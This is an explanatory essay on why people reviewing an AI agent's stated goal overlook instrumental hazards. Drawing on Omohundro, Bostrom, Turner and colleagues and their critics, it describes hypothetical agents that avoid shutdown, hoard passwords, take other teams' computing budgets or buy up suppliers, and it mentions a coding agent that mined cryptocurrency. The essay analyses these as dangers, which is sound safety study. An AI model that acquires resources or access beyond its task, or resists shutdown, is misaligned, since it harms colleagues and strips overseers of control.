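# Why people reviewing a stated goal overlook the dangers of resource acquisition and expansion

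## Goals, instrumental hazards and the armchair review

An AI system that acts on its own needs a goal specification, which is a statement of what it should achieve. This may be an instruction in plain English, a number to raise or lower, or a formula that scores the system's behaviour. People who review a goal specification before the system starts work usually read it and list what could go wrong. These lists tend to omit the danger that almost any goal can give a system reason to acquire money, computing power, access or influence. Writers on AI have described this danger for decades, but it is still easy to forget when the goal concerns a routine task such as stock control.

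Suppose a company hands its purchasing to an AI agent, a program that can place orders, send emails and pay invoices by itself. The goal is "keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost". A sensible manager with ten minutes and a notepad might write:

- It buys cheap goods that break.
- It fills the shelves with whatever costs least, screws for instance, and lets the expensive lines run out.
- It orders too much and the food spoils.
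- It picks a supplier that mistreats its workers, or one that is about to go bankrupt.
- It stacks pallets in front of the fire exits to save on storage.

This is a decent list. Nearly every item on it comes from questioning a word in the goal, such as by asking "stocked with what?" or "lowest cost to whom?"

The manager's list omits other things the agent might do. It could buy up the suppliers, or tie them into exclusive contracts, and then set the prices it pays. It could take over other teams' computing budget to forecast demand better and reduce waste, while someone else pays for the computing. It could persuade the finance department to raise its spending limit, and keep passwords it no longer needs in case they become useful. In all of these cases, the warehouse is full of the right goods, bought cheaply. The manager's list is invented, and a manager who had once lost a dispute over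 a computing budget might well have thought of that item. Evidence is needed to establish how often real reviewers think of such things.

The missing items are instrumental hazards, which are dangers that come from the means a goal favours rather than the end it names. Philosophers call something "instrumental" when people want it for the sake of something else, as they mostly want money. The manager is doing an armchair review, which means checking a goal by reading it and listing failures from memory and imagination, without a set procedure, a model or a test. The alternative is a structured method, which either fixes the questions reviewers must ask or computes or tests what the goal favours. A well-known example from chemical engineering is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. *PHAs* (Miller and Lakhani, 2025) explains that a HAZOP team uses guide words to work systematically through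 the ways a process could deviate from its design. The team has to consider the guide word "more" at every pipe, whether or not anybody is worried about that pipe.

### Odd readings and ordinary means

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two ways a harmless-looking goal could end in disaster if a machine far more capable than people pursued it.

One is perverse instantiation, in which the machine finds "some way of satisfying the criteria of its final goal" that violates its programmers' intentions. Wolf-Brenner's *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* quotes this definition from Bostrom's book. Bostrom's example is the goal of making people smile. The programmers imagine the machine telling jokes, but it paralyses everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin because that is quicker. In a commentary on the book for the Institute for Ethics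 and Emerging Technologies (IEET), John Danaher extends the example by having the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles. The machine then stimulates the part of the brain that controls them.

The other is infrastructure profusion, in which the machine turns ever more resources into means of serving its goal. Bostrom imagines a machine tasked with evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, then an unproved conjecture about the prime numbers. It converts the solar system, including the people in it, into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

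Danaher treats infrastructure profusion as a special form of perverse instantiation, which is reasonable from the programmers' side, since both outcomes would appal them. But the difference matters to someone reviewing a goal, because a reviewer can look for perverse instantiation in the wording. A reviewer who asks what else would count as a "smile" may soon think of the frozen grin. "Evaluate the Riemann hypothesis" has no such loophole, because the machine is after exactly the answer that the mathematicians want. The reviewer would have to ask what resources the work uses and what more of them would make possible, and nothing in the sentence prompts that question. In the warehouse, the shelves full of screws are a perverse instantiation, while the captured computing budget is infrastructure profusion on an office scale. The term "instrumental hazard" covers infrastructure profusion at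 the scale of an office or the solar system.

Wolf-Brenner has another objection to the smile example. If someone asks for a sandwich without mentioning that they are vegetarian, and gets ham, the order was vague and the cook has not violated their intentions. On this view, many perverse instantiations are just badly written goals, which better wording would fix. But Wolf-Brenner also argues that a system can reach a perfectly clear goal in surprising ways, even when the programmers know every action open to it. A system with three possible actions that can chain up to ten of them has 3 + 3² + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,572 possible sequences, and nobody will have looked at more than a handful. The purchasing agent can only email, order and pay, but some sequence of those actions buys a supplier.

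Danaher's account of Bostrom attributes people's failure to foresee perverse instantiation to "innate and learned biases and filters", which keep them from thinking of possibilities far outside their expectations. This explanation would apply at least as well to means that the goal never names. However, it is a claim about human psychology, and thought experiments about superintelligent machines cannot establish it.

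### Where the idea of shared means came from

The Riemann example is older than Bostrom's book. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, tentatively traces it to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. The general claim that very different goals call for the same means owes most to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The abstract of Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, begins, "One might imagine that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless." It then argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that acquiring resources is one of these. Omohundro's standard illustration is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013)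 explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so its goal gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the "instrumental convergence thesis", which holds that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. Bostrom's 2014 book added terms for failure modes. Recent work still starts from Omohundro and Bostrom, such as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025), which cites them as the foundational sources on resource acquisition.

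Bostrom's point about tax returns helps explain why a reviewer might overlook the hazard. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12* quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that stories of AI takeover project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Pinker is surely right that a machine need not have a lust for power. But someone who thinks acquisition comes from temperament will see no temperament in a stock-control program and so overlook the danger. The argument from shared means requires only that the program be good at finding what helps it reach its goal.

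The argument is also short. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that a nine-year-old nephew easily understood the companion argument, that a chess robot has reason to avoid being switched off, and explained it to friends. Omohundro also reports that adults at the lectures had stood up, red in the face, and shouted objections. These are one advocate's anecdotes, but if a child can follow the reasoning, its difficulty can hardly explain why reviewers leave instrumental hazards off their lists, so it makes sense to look at how people come up with the items. Bostrom warned in 2012 that even someone who accepts the thesis cannot predict what an agent will do, since it may pursue these intermediate aims in ways "that do not readily occur to us".

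### How to judge a review

The obvious measure of a review is its coverage, the share of real hazards that it finds. If a goal carries forty real hazards and the review lists ten of them, coverage is 25 per cent. In practice, the total is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the hazards.

One way round this comes from biologists who count animals. They catch some, tag them, let them go, and later catch a second batch; the share of tagged animals in the second batch gives an estimate of the whole population. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, did the same with hazards. If two teams work independently and list N₁ and N₂ hazards, of which N₁₂ appear on both lists, the estimated total is

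N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂.

Their case was a British Ministry of Defence project in which two contractors competed to supply the same equipment, with the same requirements and safety standard. Halfway through, one had listed 46 hazards and the other 40, with only 22 in common. The formula gives a total of about 84, so each team had found roughly half (55 and 48 per cent). One contractor had missed inadequate ventilation and the other excessive vibration. By the end the lists stood at 40 and 41 with 35 in common, which puts each team's share above 85 per cent. The two stages are not quite comparable, because the midpoint lists included optional extras that the customer later dropped. Without those, the midpoint shares are 67 and 49 per cent. Some of the mismatch between the lists also came from differences between the two designs. Even so, experienced safety engineers using HAZOP and checklists as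 well as their memories had still missed a good part of the hazards halfway through, so a ten-minute review with a notepad is unlikely to do better.

The formula assumes that the two lists are independent and that no hazard is easier to find than another. Suppose two managers each list ten hazards for the warehouse goal, and nine appear on both lists. The estimated total is 100/9, or about eleven, so each manager appears to have found 90 per cent of the hazards. If there are also ten instrumental hazards that neither manager thought of, the real total is 21 and each has found fewer than half. Agreement between reviewers is therefore little evidence of good coverage if they share a blind spot, and the question here is whether they do.

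Records of real accidents are a better check, because accidents happen whether or not anyone has listed the hazards. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy gathered 51 incident descriptions from seven Finnish process plants and another 18 from a databank to make this check. Jouko Suokas, who proposed coverage as a measure of hazard identification, counted only the hazards that a method sets out to find. He used a separate measure, validity, for the share of hazards in accident reports that the method had identified. According to Caseley and colleagues, HAZOP scored 89 per cent on coverage in Suokas's studies but 71 per cent on validity. For goals, the broader sense of coverage, which counts all real hazards, is more useful because instrumental hazards may lie outside what reviewers think they are looking for.

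Coverage cannot be the only test of a review, because false alarms matter too. A reviewer who wrote "it may seek power" under every goal would never miss an instrumental hazard, but people would soon stop reading the warnings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause catastrophe, points out that whether an omission from a goal is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. In Omohundro's chess example, a program that can only choose chess moves cannot rob a bank, whatever its goal. An agent with an email account and a company card can do much more, so the same sentence about the warehouse could be safe in a spreadsheet but unsafe when given to the agent. An unforeseen method is not necessarily bad either. Wolf-Brenner recalls the move with which the program AlphaGo stunned the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which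 the program estimated a human player had a one in 10,000 chance of choosing. Its programmers had not anticipated the move, but they had built the program to find moves like it.

Reviewers may also not know how much they have missed. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, a study of risk analysis at a chemical plant, held that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated. A reviewer who finds 60 per cent of the hazards and believes the list complete has arguably done more harm than one who finds half and adds "we did not consider what the agent might acquire", because the checking stops there. The added note gives the next reviewer something to investigate.

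Even if reviewers found every hazard in a stated goal, that would not make the system safe. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* distinguishes faults in the specification from goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to competently pursue something other than what its training rewarded. Reviewers can't detect goal misgeneralisation by reading the stated goal.

There is little direct evidence on how well people review goals for AI systems. Most of the existing evidence is about people looking for faults in machines, plans, or reward functions, the rules that give a learning system a score for each state or action. These findings may apply to AI goals to different degrees. A reviewer can check a machine's parts one by one, but the warehouse goal is only eight words long, and a machine such as a pump does not search for new ways to do its job. Someone reviewing a plan looks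 for reasons it might fail, but an agent that buys its suppliers has achieved its goal. Reward functions are the closest comparison because they specify goals, but a system in a small simulated world may have very little to acquire.

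## The order for a million paperclips

In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, a machine with the goal of making as many paperclips as possible turns everything within reach into paperclips. A reviewer could spot the fault by reading the goal, because "as many as possible" sets no upper limit. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the obvious repair, putting in a number, does not work.

Suppose the order is for exactly one million paperclips. The machine makes them and counts a million, but its sensors or records could be wrong, so there is always a small chance that it made only 999,999. If its only aim is to make success as probable as possible, counting again is better than stopping. Building better sensors is better than just recounting, and building a factory for those sensors may be better still. The order limits how many paperclips the machine makes, but not how many sensors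 and factories it builds to check them. *Superintelligence 12* describes the same outcome for an order of only ten paperclips.

A customer who orders a million paperclips would be happy with 999,999. "Make a million paperclips" and "make it as certain as possible that there are a million paperclips" sound like the same order to a person. They differ only in what happens after the paperclips are made.

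### What certainty costs

Some invented numbers show what decides whether the machine stops. Suppose that after the first count its doubt is 0.001, meaning one chance in a thousand that the order is incomplete. Each extra unit of resources, say another bank of sensors with computers to run it, halves the doubt. After n units the doubt is

0.001 × (1/2)ⁿ

and the nth unit has raised the probability of success by that same amount, because halving a quantity removes as much as it leaves. The first unit gains 0.0005 and the second 0.00025. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if units cost nothing, every unit is worth taking, including the thousandth.

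Now suppose that each unit the machine acquires lowers its score by 0.000001, on a scale where success counts as 1. A unit is then worth acquiring only if it raises the probability of success by more than one in a million. The ninth unit raises it by 0.001/512, or about 0.00000195, but the tenth would raise it by only 0.001/1,024, or about 0.00000098, so the machine stops after nine.

Halving is a generous assumption, since a second camera often repeats the mistakes of the first. If the doubt falls more slowly, as 0.001/(n + 1), the machine takes more:

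| Cost per unit | Units taken if each one halves the doubt | Units taken if the doubt falls as 0.001/(n + 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 9 | 31 |
| 0.000000001 | 19 | 999 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit |

So a small cost can be enough to stop the expansion, but only if the goal includes it. An electricity bill that somebody else pays counts as zero under the paperclip order, however large it is. Similarly, "at the lowest cost" in the warehouse purchasing agent's goal covers what the company pays for stock. If nobody has thought to include the other teams' computing budget, the agent can treat it as free.

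A machine that needs only 99 per cent confidence takes no extra units, because its doubt of 0.001 is already below the 0.01 limit. If the first count had left a doubt of 0.05, it would take three units to bring the doubt down to 0.00625, then stop. Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that designers build agents to "satisfice" in this way, carrying out any plan that clears a threshold. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, doubt that this would make a system safe, because building a second, powerful machine to do the job would also clear the threshold, and the first machine has no reason to avoid doing so.

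### From paperclips to most goals

Nothing in the arithmetic depends on paperclips. The general argument runs as follows:

1. The system takes whichever available course of action best serves its goal.
2. For most goals, more money, computing power, access or influence would make success likelier or more complete.
3. The system can get more of these, at a cost (as its goal counts costs) that is smaller than the gain.
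4. Neither the goal nor any outside limit rules this out.
5. So, for most goals, the system will acquire more than the task seems to need.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that many writers infer danger from the usefulness of resources and skip most of the steps in between. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad therefore separates the claim that power would help an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it. Thorstad argues that the leading arguments fail to establish the much stronger claim that the agent will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

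Arguments for that strongest claim need extra premises. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson set out one such argument in *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024), without taking a position on whether it succeeds. Its first premise is that people cannot fully specify what they care about. A system with a faulty goal would have reason to disrupt the surroundings people need to live, because it could dismantle almost anything for resources. Restrictions would fail if the system were powerful enough, since it could work through people, copy itself, or use methods nobody foresaw.

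The warehouse manager would want to know beforehand if an agent was going to take over another team's computing budget, even though that is far less serious than disempowering humanity. Several of the best objections to the argument apply only to the catastrophe, and don't rule out smaller problems like this one.

### Resources nobody asked the machine to leave alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to turn Omohundro's argument into mathematics. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent can act in each one. Some actions use up resources, while others produce them. A utility function scores the final state of every region, and the agent chooses the plan with the highest total score.

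The interesting regions are those to which the agent is indifferent, meaning that nothing that happens there changes its score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for a region a "cheap lunch" if it gives back whatever resources it borrows and brings in something extra. Solar panels are an example, since they take energy to build and later repay it. The paper proves three theorems:

- Suppose there is a cheap lunch in a region to which the agent is indifferent, and it needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle. Then at least one optimal plan takes resources from that region.
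- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
- This still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is bigger than the most it could lose there.

A toy example, the "Bit Universe", shows how this works. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a digit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. Suppose a region covered by the goal contains four 0s, and a region outside it contains the row 0110. The best plan burns all four digits of 0110 and uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s. The agent is indifferent to the second region, but its plan would still harm anyone who lived there.

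The theorems are not deep, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that readers who already find Omohundro's argument obvious will think them trivial. They are useful because they make the argument's assumptions explicit. The agent always finds the best plan, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede is close to assuming omniscience. Only the final state counts, so a plan that takes a century scores as well as one that reaches the same state in an hour. There must also be actions that gain the agent more resources than they use. In the model, the agent trades only while trading brings in more than taking would, which is a reply to people who expect machines to trade with us peacefully because trade is also useful for most goals.

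### Counting reward functions

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) studied which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They used Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves step by step between a fixed set of states. An optimal policy is a way of acting that earns the highest total reward under a given reward function.

They define the power of a state s as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many reward functions:

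POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total reward that an optimal policy earns from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent did not choose its starting state, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. The second is higher because the larger of two random numbers averages more than a single one.

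Turner and colleagues define what "most" reward functions favour by taking a reward function and shuffling which state gets which reward. Imagine an agent that can switch itself off for good, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. Only its long-run average reward counts, and the three outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Of the six possible orders, two give the top reward to being off and four give it to one of the rooms, so staying on is optimal twice as often. With 1,000 rooms, switching off would be best in one of every 1,001 shuffles. Turner and colleagues make the same point with the video game Pac-Man. Dying leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of futures open, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even ones that have nothing to do with the game's usual score.

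This result concerns keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues offer only a conjecture about accumulating resources at the expense of others. Their theorems also cover only optimal policies in finite models, and they note that even superhuman trained systems are rarely optimal in complex environments.

Thorstad answers the counting argument by replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or an intelligent agent would treat being there as much the same as being off, in which case the number of states isn't a good guide to what it would do.

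Thorstad also questions what we can learn about an actual agent by shuffling its rewards. Someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100 would prefer to rob her if the two values were swapped, but that doesn't mean this person came close to being a robber. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They accept that designers try to write good reward functions rather than pick from the shuffles at random, but think it may still be hard to write one that doesn't reward bad kinds of power-seeking.

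Thorstad is right that counting goals cannot predict what a particular system will do. A reviewer has one goal to check, and if most of the goals made by shuffling its rewards favour keeping options open, that is only a reason to check it more carefully. When the goal is a reward function in a small enough model, the reviewer can compute its optimal policy instead.

### When more is not worth having

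In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow argues that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow in many ways, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, suppose a superintelligent machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. It would have no reason to acquire advanced technology or hoard resources, since doing so "would only keep you waiting longer for your milk".

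Gallow then considers a perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In any single decision between two acts, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if only one of them brings in resources. In more complicated decisions, Gallow finds three biases: towards acts that leave less to chance, towards preserving the agent's present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. None of these is a bias towards acquiring resources. An agent with the third bias may well prefer a round of Russian roulette to a safe option if the safe option ends the game and surviving the roulette leads to another choice.

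The milk example works because the goal is urgent, so any detour that causes delay is a drawback. Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed that delay does no harm, and under that assumption the machine loses nothing by taking the time to build a dairy. Real goals fall in between. "Keep the warehouse stocked" has no end date, and an agent with years of orders ahead has plenty of time to benefit from a detour. According to the notes in *Superintelligence 12*, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to satisfy make building infrastructure less worthwhile.

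Random desires are a less convincing model of a written goal. Gallow lets the agent have a preference about every detail of the world, including how it gets its results. It is as likely to dislike owning the suppliers as to like it, so the preferences cancel out on average. But if a company writes "keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost", that goal, read literally, ranks outcomes by stock and cost alone, and nothing else affects the ranking. Gallow notes that the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues assume an agent with this kind of indifference, and considers it unrealistic for agents in the real world. That may well be right, but the assumption fits written goals rather well.

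### How much is enough?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that whether acquiring resources is better for an agent depends on the alternative. Almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but agents rarely face that choice, and extreme resources are often no better than moderate ones. If you want to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now, a dollar will do as well as a million dollars. Sharadin concludes that the frightening version of the argument, in which agents with almost any goal have reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, is false.

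Bostrom's bounded paperclip order is meant to answer this. A million dollars does make getting the gum slightly more certain, since you could send somebody to a second shop if the first had run out. An agent that cares only about the probability of getting gum always has a little more to gain. But the gain is so small that almost any drawback would outweigh it, as the tenth unit showed. So Sharadin is right about agents whose goals take account of the resources they use, while Bostrom is right about agents that lose nothing by expanding. Sharadin suggests, half in jest, that a basic income for machines would remove their reason to seek extreme resources. That would work on a machine satisfied with a 99 per cent chance of success, but not on one that wants to be as sure as possible.

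The purchasing agent could do real damage to its colleagues' work with only moderate resources, without controlling most of the company's computers, let alone the solar system.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks the claim may predict little because it is not always possible to rank an agent's options by how much power they offer. For example, buying a supplier gives the purchasing agent control over one line of goods but ties up money that it could have used for others, so it is unclear whether the purchase leaves the agent with more power.

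### Machines that do not maximise anything

These models all describe agents that choose the best plan for a goal. Engineers train today's AI systems on text, examples and rewards, and a trained system may not pursue its stated goal this way. Thorstad tested GPT-4o, now an old OpenAI model, with a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a machine with the goal of curing cancer as quickly as possible gives everybody tumours so that it can test treatments. GPT-4o refused to consider the plan and explained why it would be wrong. One reader of *Superintelligence 12* had made a similar point years earlier, arguing that a machine that can understand "make 10 paperclips" can presumably also understand "without killing people or otherwise disturbing or destroying the world".

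This is a serious objection to the idea that a badly worded goal leads straight to disaster. A system that fills the gaps in an instruction with common sense is much safer than one that treats every gap as permission. But giving tumours to all of humanity is about as easy to refuse as a plan can be. Asking for a bigger computing budget doesn't seem wrong, because employees normally do it. A model's answer in conversation also doesn't settle what it will do as an agent with tools and a long task; at least one AI coding agent has gone as far as mining cryptocurrency.

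Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that practical systems have to rely on rules of thumb, and that their model cannot predict when such a system would start to seize resources. But they argue that if an ideal agent would strip a region of its resources, a sufficiently powerful system that roughly approximates one would probably do so too, once it worked out how. Turner and colleagues similarly expect their main conclusions to carry over to trained systems, because the field is trying to bring those systems closer to the optimum, but no theorem supports either expectation.

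A better model might help, but Kovarik and colleagues explain why one is hard to build. To test the argument for extinction, a model would need outcomes that could stand for human extinction and at least some of these features: an environment the agent can take apart, other agents or forces that respond to it, and restrictions inside the environment that the agent can tamper with. The model would also have to be simple enough for experts to find near-optimal strategies and prove that they are near-optimal, and adding those features makes this harder.

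### Why the wording gives so little away

If the order were for a million stamps instead of a million paperclips, a reviewer would list different failures, such as stamps with the wrong price or no glue. The reason to expand would be the same, as it would for goals involving digits of pi or warehouse stock, because it comes from working out how to reach a goal, whatever the goal is. Reviewers therefore can't find this hazard in the wording of any one goal, even though most goals share it.

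Reading closely can even make matters worse, because a reviewer who replaces "as many as possible" with "one million" has fixed a real fault and may reasonably feel that the goal is now safe. Adding a deadline, a spending limit or "stop when you are 99 per cent sure" does help. But a goal without those words looks normal, because people who ask a colleague to order paperclips don't say when to stop counting them.

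### Starting from the goal instead of the disaster

People can find this hazard by sitting and thinking, as Omohundro and Bostrom did. Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the arguments before their own as "purely philosophical". Gallow writes that the dangers of AI "are not easily identified from the armchair", but the danger that Gallow's paper examines was identified that way.

Omohundro and Bostrom found this danger by reasoning from ends to means. Omohundro asked what would help his chess robot win, and only afterwards does it become clear that the answers are bad for everyone else. This reasoning does not require anyone to imagine a disaster first, as listing possible failures does.

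A reviewer who asks what would help keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest cost will find the items missing from the manager's list, including the computing budget and the spare passwords. This is weak evidence that the question works, because whoever makes up an example already knows what it leaves out.

The reasoning also doesn't require exact predictions. Benson-Tilsen and Soares compare it to playing chess against a much stronger program, where you can be fairly sure the program will win even though you can't predict its next move. Similarly, a reviewer can be right that more computing power would help an agent without knowing how the agent would get it.

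So the claim that unaided thought cannot find instrumental hazards is false. A narrower claim still stands about the usual way of reviewing a goal, in which somebody reads it and writes down what might go wrong. Omohundro and Bostrom were specialists thinking about intelligent machines in general, with no particular goal to approve by a deadline. They also had to discover the argument, whereas a manager who has heard it only has to remember to ask what would help achieve the goal. If reviewers must ask that question of every goal, they are no longer strictly doing an armchair review, because they have at least the beginnings of a set procedure.

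One weakness of the question is that it always has an answer, since more money would help with nearly everything. The steps of the general argument suggest narrower questions: which resources this particular system can reach, whether its goal takes their cost into account, and at what point it would have enough. The manager can answer some of this without examining the system. But whether the agent would stop after nine units or continue past nine hundred depends on its permissions, its training and who pays for the computers, which the manager will have to check.

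## The car that would not start: causes missing from a list

The manager's list for the warehouse includes nothing the agent might acquire. That would matter less if the manager noticed that something was missing, because they could then keep looking or ask a colleague. Psychologists have tested whether people notice when a list of causes leaves out a whole category, and their best-known example is a car that will not start.

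In *Fault Trees* (2012, first published in 1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that would not start. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The full tree had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, mischief such as vandalism, and "all other problems".

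Three groups of college students saw different versions of the tree. One group saw the full tree, another saw it without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and the third saw it without the battery, fuel and other engine branches. The students then imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many delays came from each branch on the page.

If the students with the shorter trees had allowed for the missing causes, they would have moved those delays to "other". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) calculate in *Facts vs. Fears* that removing the starting, ignition and mischief branches should have raised "other" from 7.8 delays in 100 to 46.8. It rose only to about 16. The students therefore put about eight of the 39 delays from the missing branches under "other", and blamed the remaining 31 or so on the battery, the fuel system and the engine,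 which were the branches they could see.

The students did this even though the instructions said that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities" and they had a box for whatever was missing. A second study replicated the result and also found that people who saw a shorter tree thought the car was less likely to fail in the first place. If the same happens with goals, a short list of hazards will make a goal look safer than it is.

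Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made that kind of problem seem more important, while adding detail to a branch made little difference. A manager who lists broken goods, surplus screws and spoiled food separately may therefore come to think that bad stock makes up most of the risk.

### Mechanics

Students may not know much about cars, so the researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics' figure for "other" rose only about half as much as it should have, compared with one-fifth for the students. Slovic and colleagues still describe the mechanics as "almost as insensitive as lay persons" to the missing branches.

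Later work suggests a larger benefit from experience. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust completely.

### Why "other" stays too small

There are at least three possible reasons for the error, and Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tried to separate them:

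- Availability: people do not think of the missing causes.
- Ambiguity: people are unsure where a branch ends, and might count a faulty starter motor as a battery problem.
- Credibility: people trust that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes.

Only the first explanation is a failure of imagination. A student who gets a diagram from a psychologist has some reason to trust it. If that trust fully explained the results, we could learn little from the experiments about people who write their own lists. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was, and separately observed people generating causes. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to fault trees and that ambiguity added to it.

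Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Jay Russo had already found evidence for availability in a 1988 study of managers. The error shrank when the managers thought of more causes themselves, as one would expect if "other" had seemed small because they had nothing in mind to put there.

Another set of experiments supports the same conclusion. *Hypothesis Generation* (Gettys, Manning and colleagues, 1980) reports on three years of research for the US Office of Naval Research. The researchers told people which courses a student had taken and asked what the student's main subject might be. They could calculate the right probabilities from 166,858 enrolment records at the University of Oklahoma. People gave too much probability to the subjects they were considering and too little to "all other hypotheses". They did better if the researchers first asked them to think of some of those other subjects, or showed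 them examples.

A line such as "other risks may exist" at the end of a hazard review probably does little good, because it doesn't bring any particular risk to mind.

In a follow-up, Gettys and colleagues compared people who judged a ready-made list with people who judged a list they had written themselves. Both groups were overconfident, but those who had written their own lists were more so. The researchers suggest that people who write their own list, as the manager with the notepad did, have already put most of their good ideas on it and have few left about what might be missing.

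### Three or four causes out of twenty

In *Hypothesis generation in an automobile malfunction inference task*, Mehle (1980) gave written descriptions of faulty cars to mechanics from a university motor pool and to undergraduates who said they knew something about cars. Both groups thought aloud while they looked for explanations. Their lists were short, averaging 3.43 possible causes per problem for the students and 3.36 for the mechanics.

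Mehle then merged everybody's lists and threw out the illogical answers, which left an average of 17.8 possible causes per problem. The full total, estimated with a mathematical model, was about 21.5. The average person had found 19 per cent of the merged list, or 16 per cent of the estimated total.

Mehle also asked people how likely it was that the real cause was on their list. When Mehle spread these estimates over the merged lists, the probabilities added up to 5.04 instead of 1, so as a group, people were far too confident that their lists included the real cause.

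Counting causes gives the same weight to a dead battery and a squirrel in the engine, though, and Mehle could not compare the quality of the two groups' lists. The mechanics' three causes may well have been the three to check first. The experiments with university courses answer this objection better, because the researchers knew how probable each answer was. They told people to ignore any subject with less than a 2 per cent chance. In one experiment, a perfect list under that rule would have included the right subject 88.9 per cent of the time. Students' lists included it 47.7 per cent of the time, and professional curriculum advisers' lists 50.6 per cent. So people were missing likely answers as well as far-fetched ones.

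In another test, Gettys and colleagues chose the three most plausible answers to each problem and counted how many people found them. Only 19.9 per cent found all three, half found at least two, and 92 per cent found at least one. Nearly everyone had at least one sensible answer, which helps explain why short lists feel adequate.

Some people listed more than twice as many hypotheses as others. General intelligence and academic achievement were only weakly related to how many hypotheses people listed. The best predictor, with a correlation of 0.51, was a test in which people think of unusual uses for a household object such as a coat hanger. The experiments did not test whether people who list many hypotheses would also be good at reviewing AI goals, which might draw on the same skill because an agent's email account has unusual uses too.

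### Why the search stops

Gettys and colleagues trace both problems, the short lists and the misplaced confidence, to memory. To judge whether a list is complete, people have to compare it with the possibilities that are not on it. But they have to retrieve those from the same memory that failed to supply them earlier, so the causes missing from the list are also missing from the check. The researchers say that people in this position feel "fat and happy" when they ought to feel thin and worried.

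People also seem to stop early because they are looking for the leading explanations rather than every possible one. In an earlier study by Gettys and Fisher, people added a new hypothesis only if it could compete with the best ones they already had. That is sensible when a car won't start, because a driver whose first three guesses are wrong can think again. It is less sensible when approving an AI agent's goal, because an unlikely hazard may be the most serious and may do its damage before anyone reviews the goal again.

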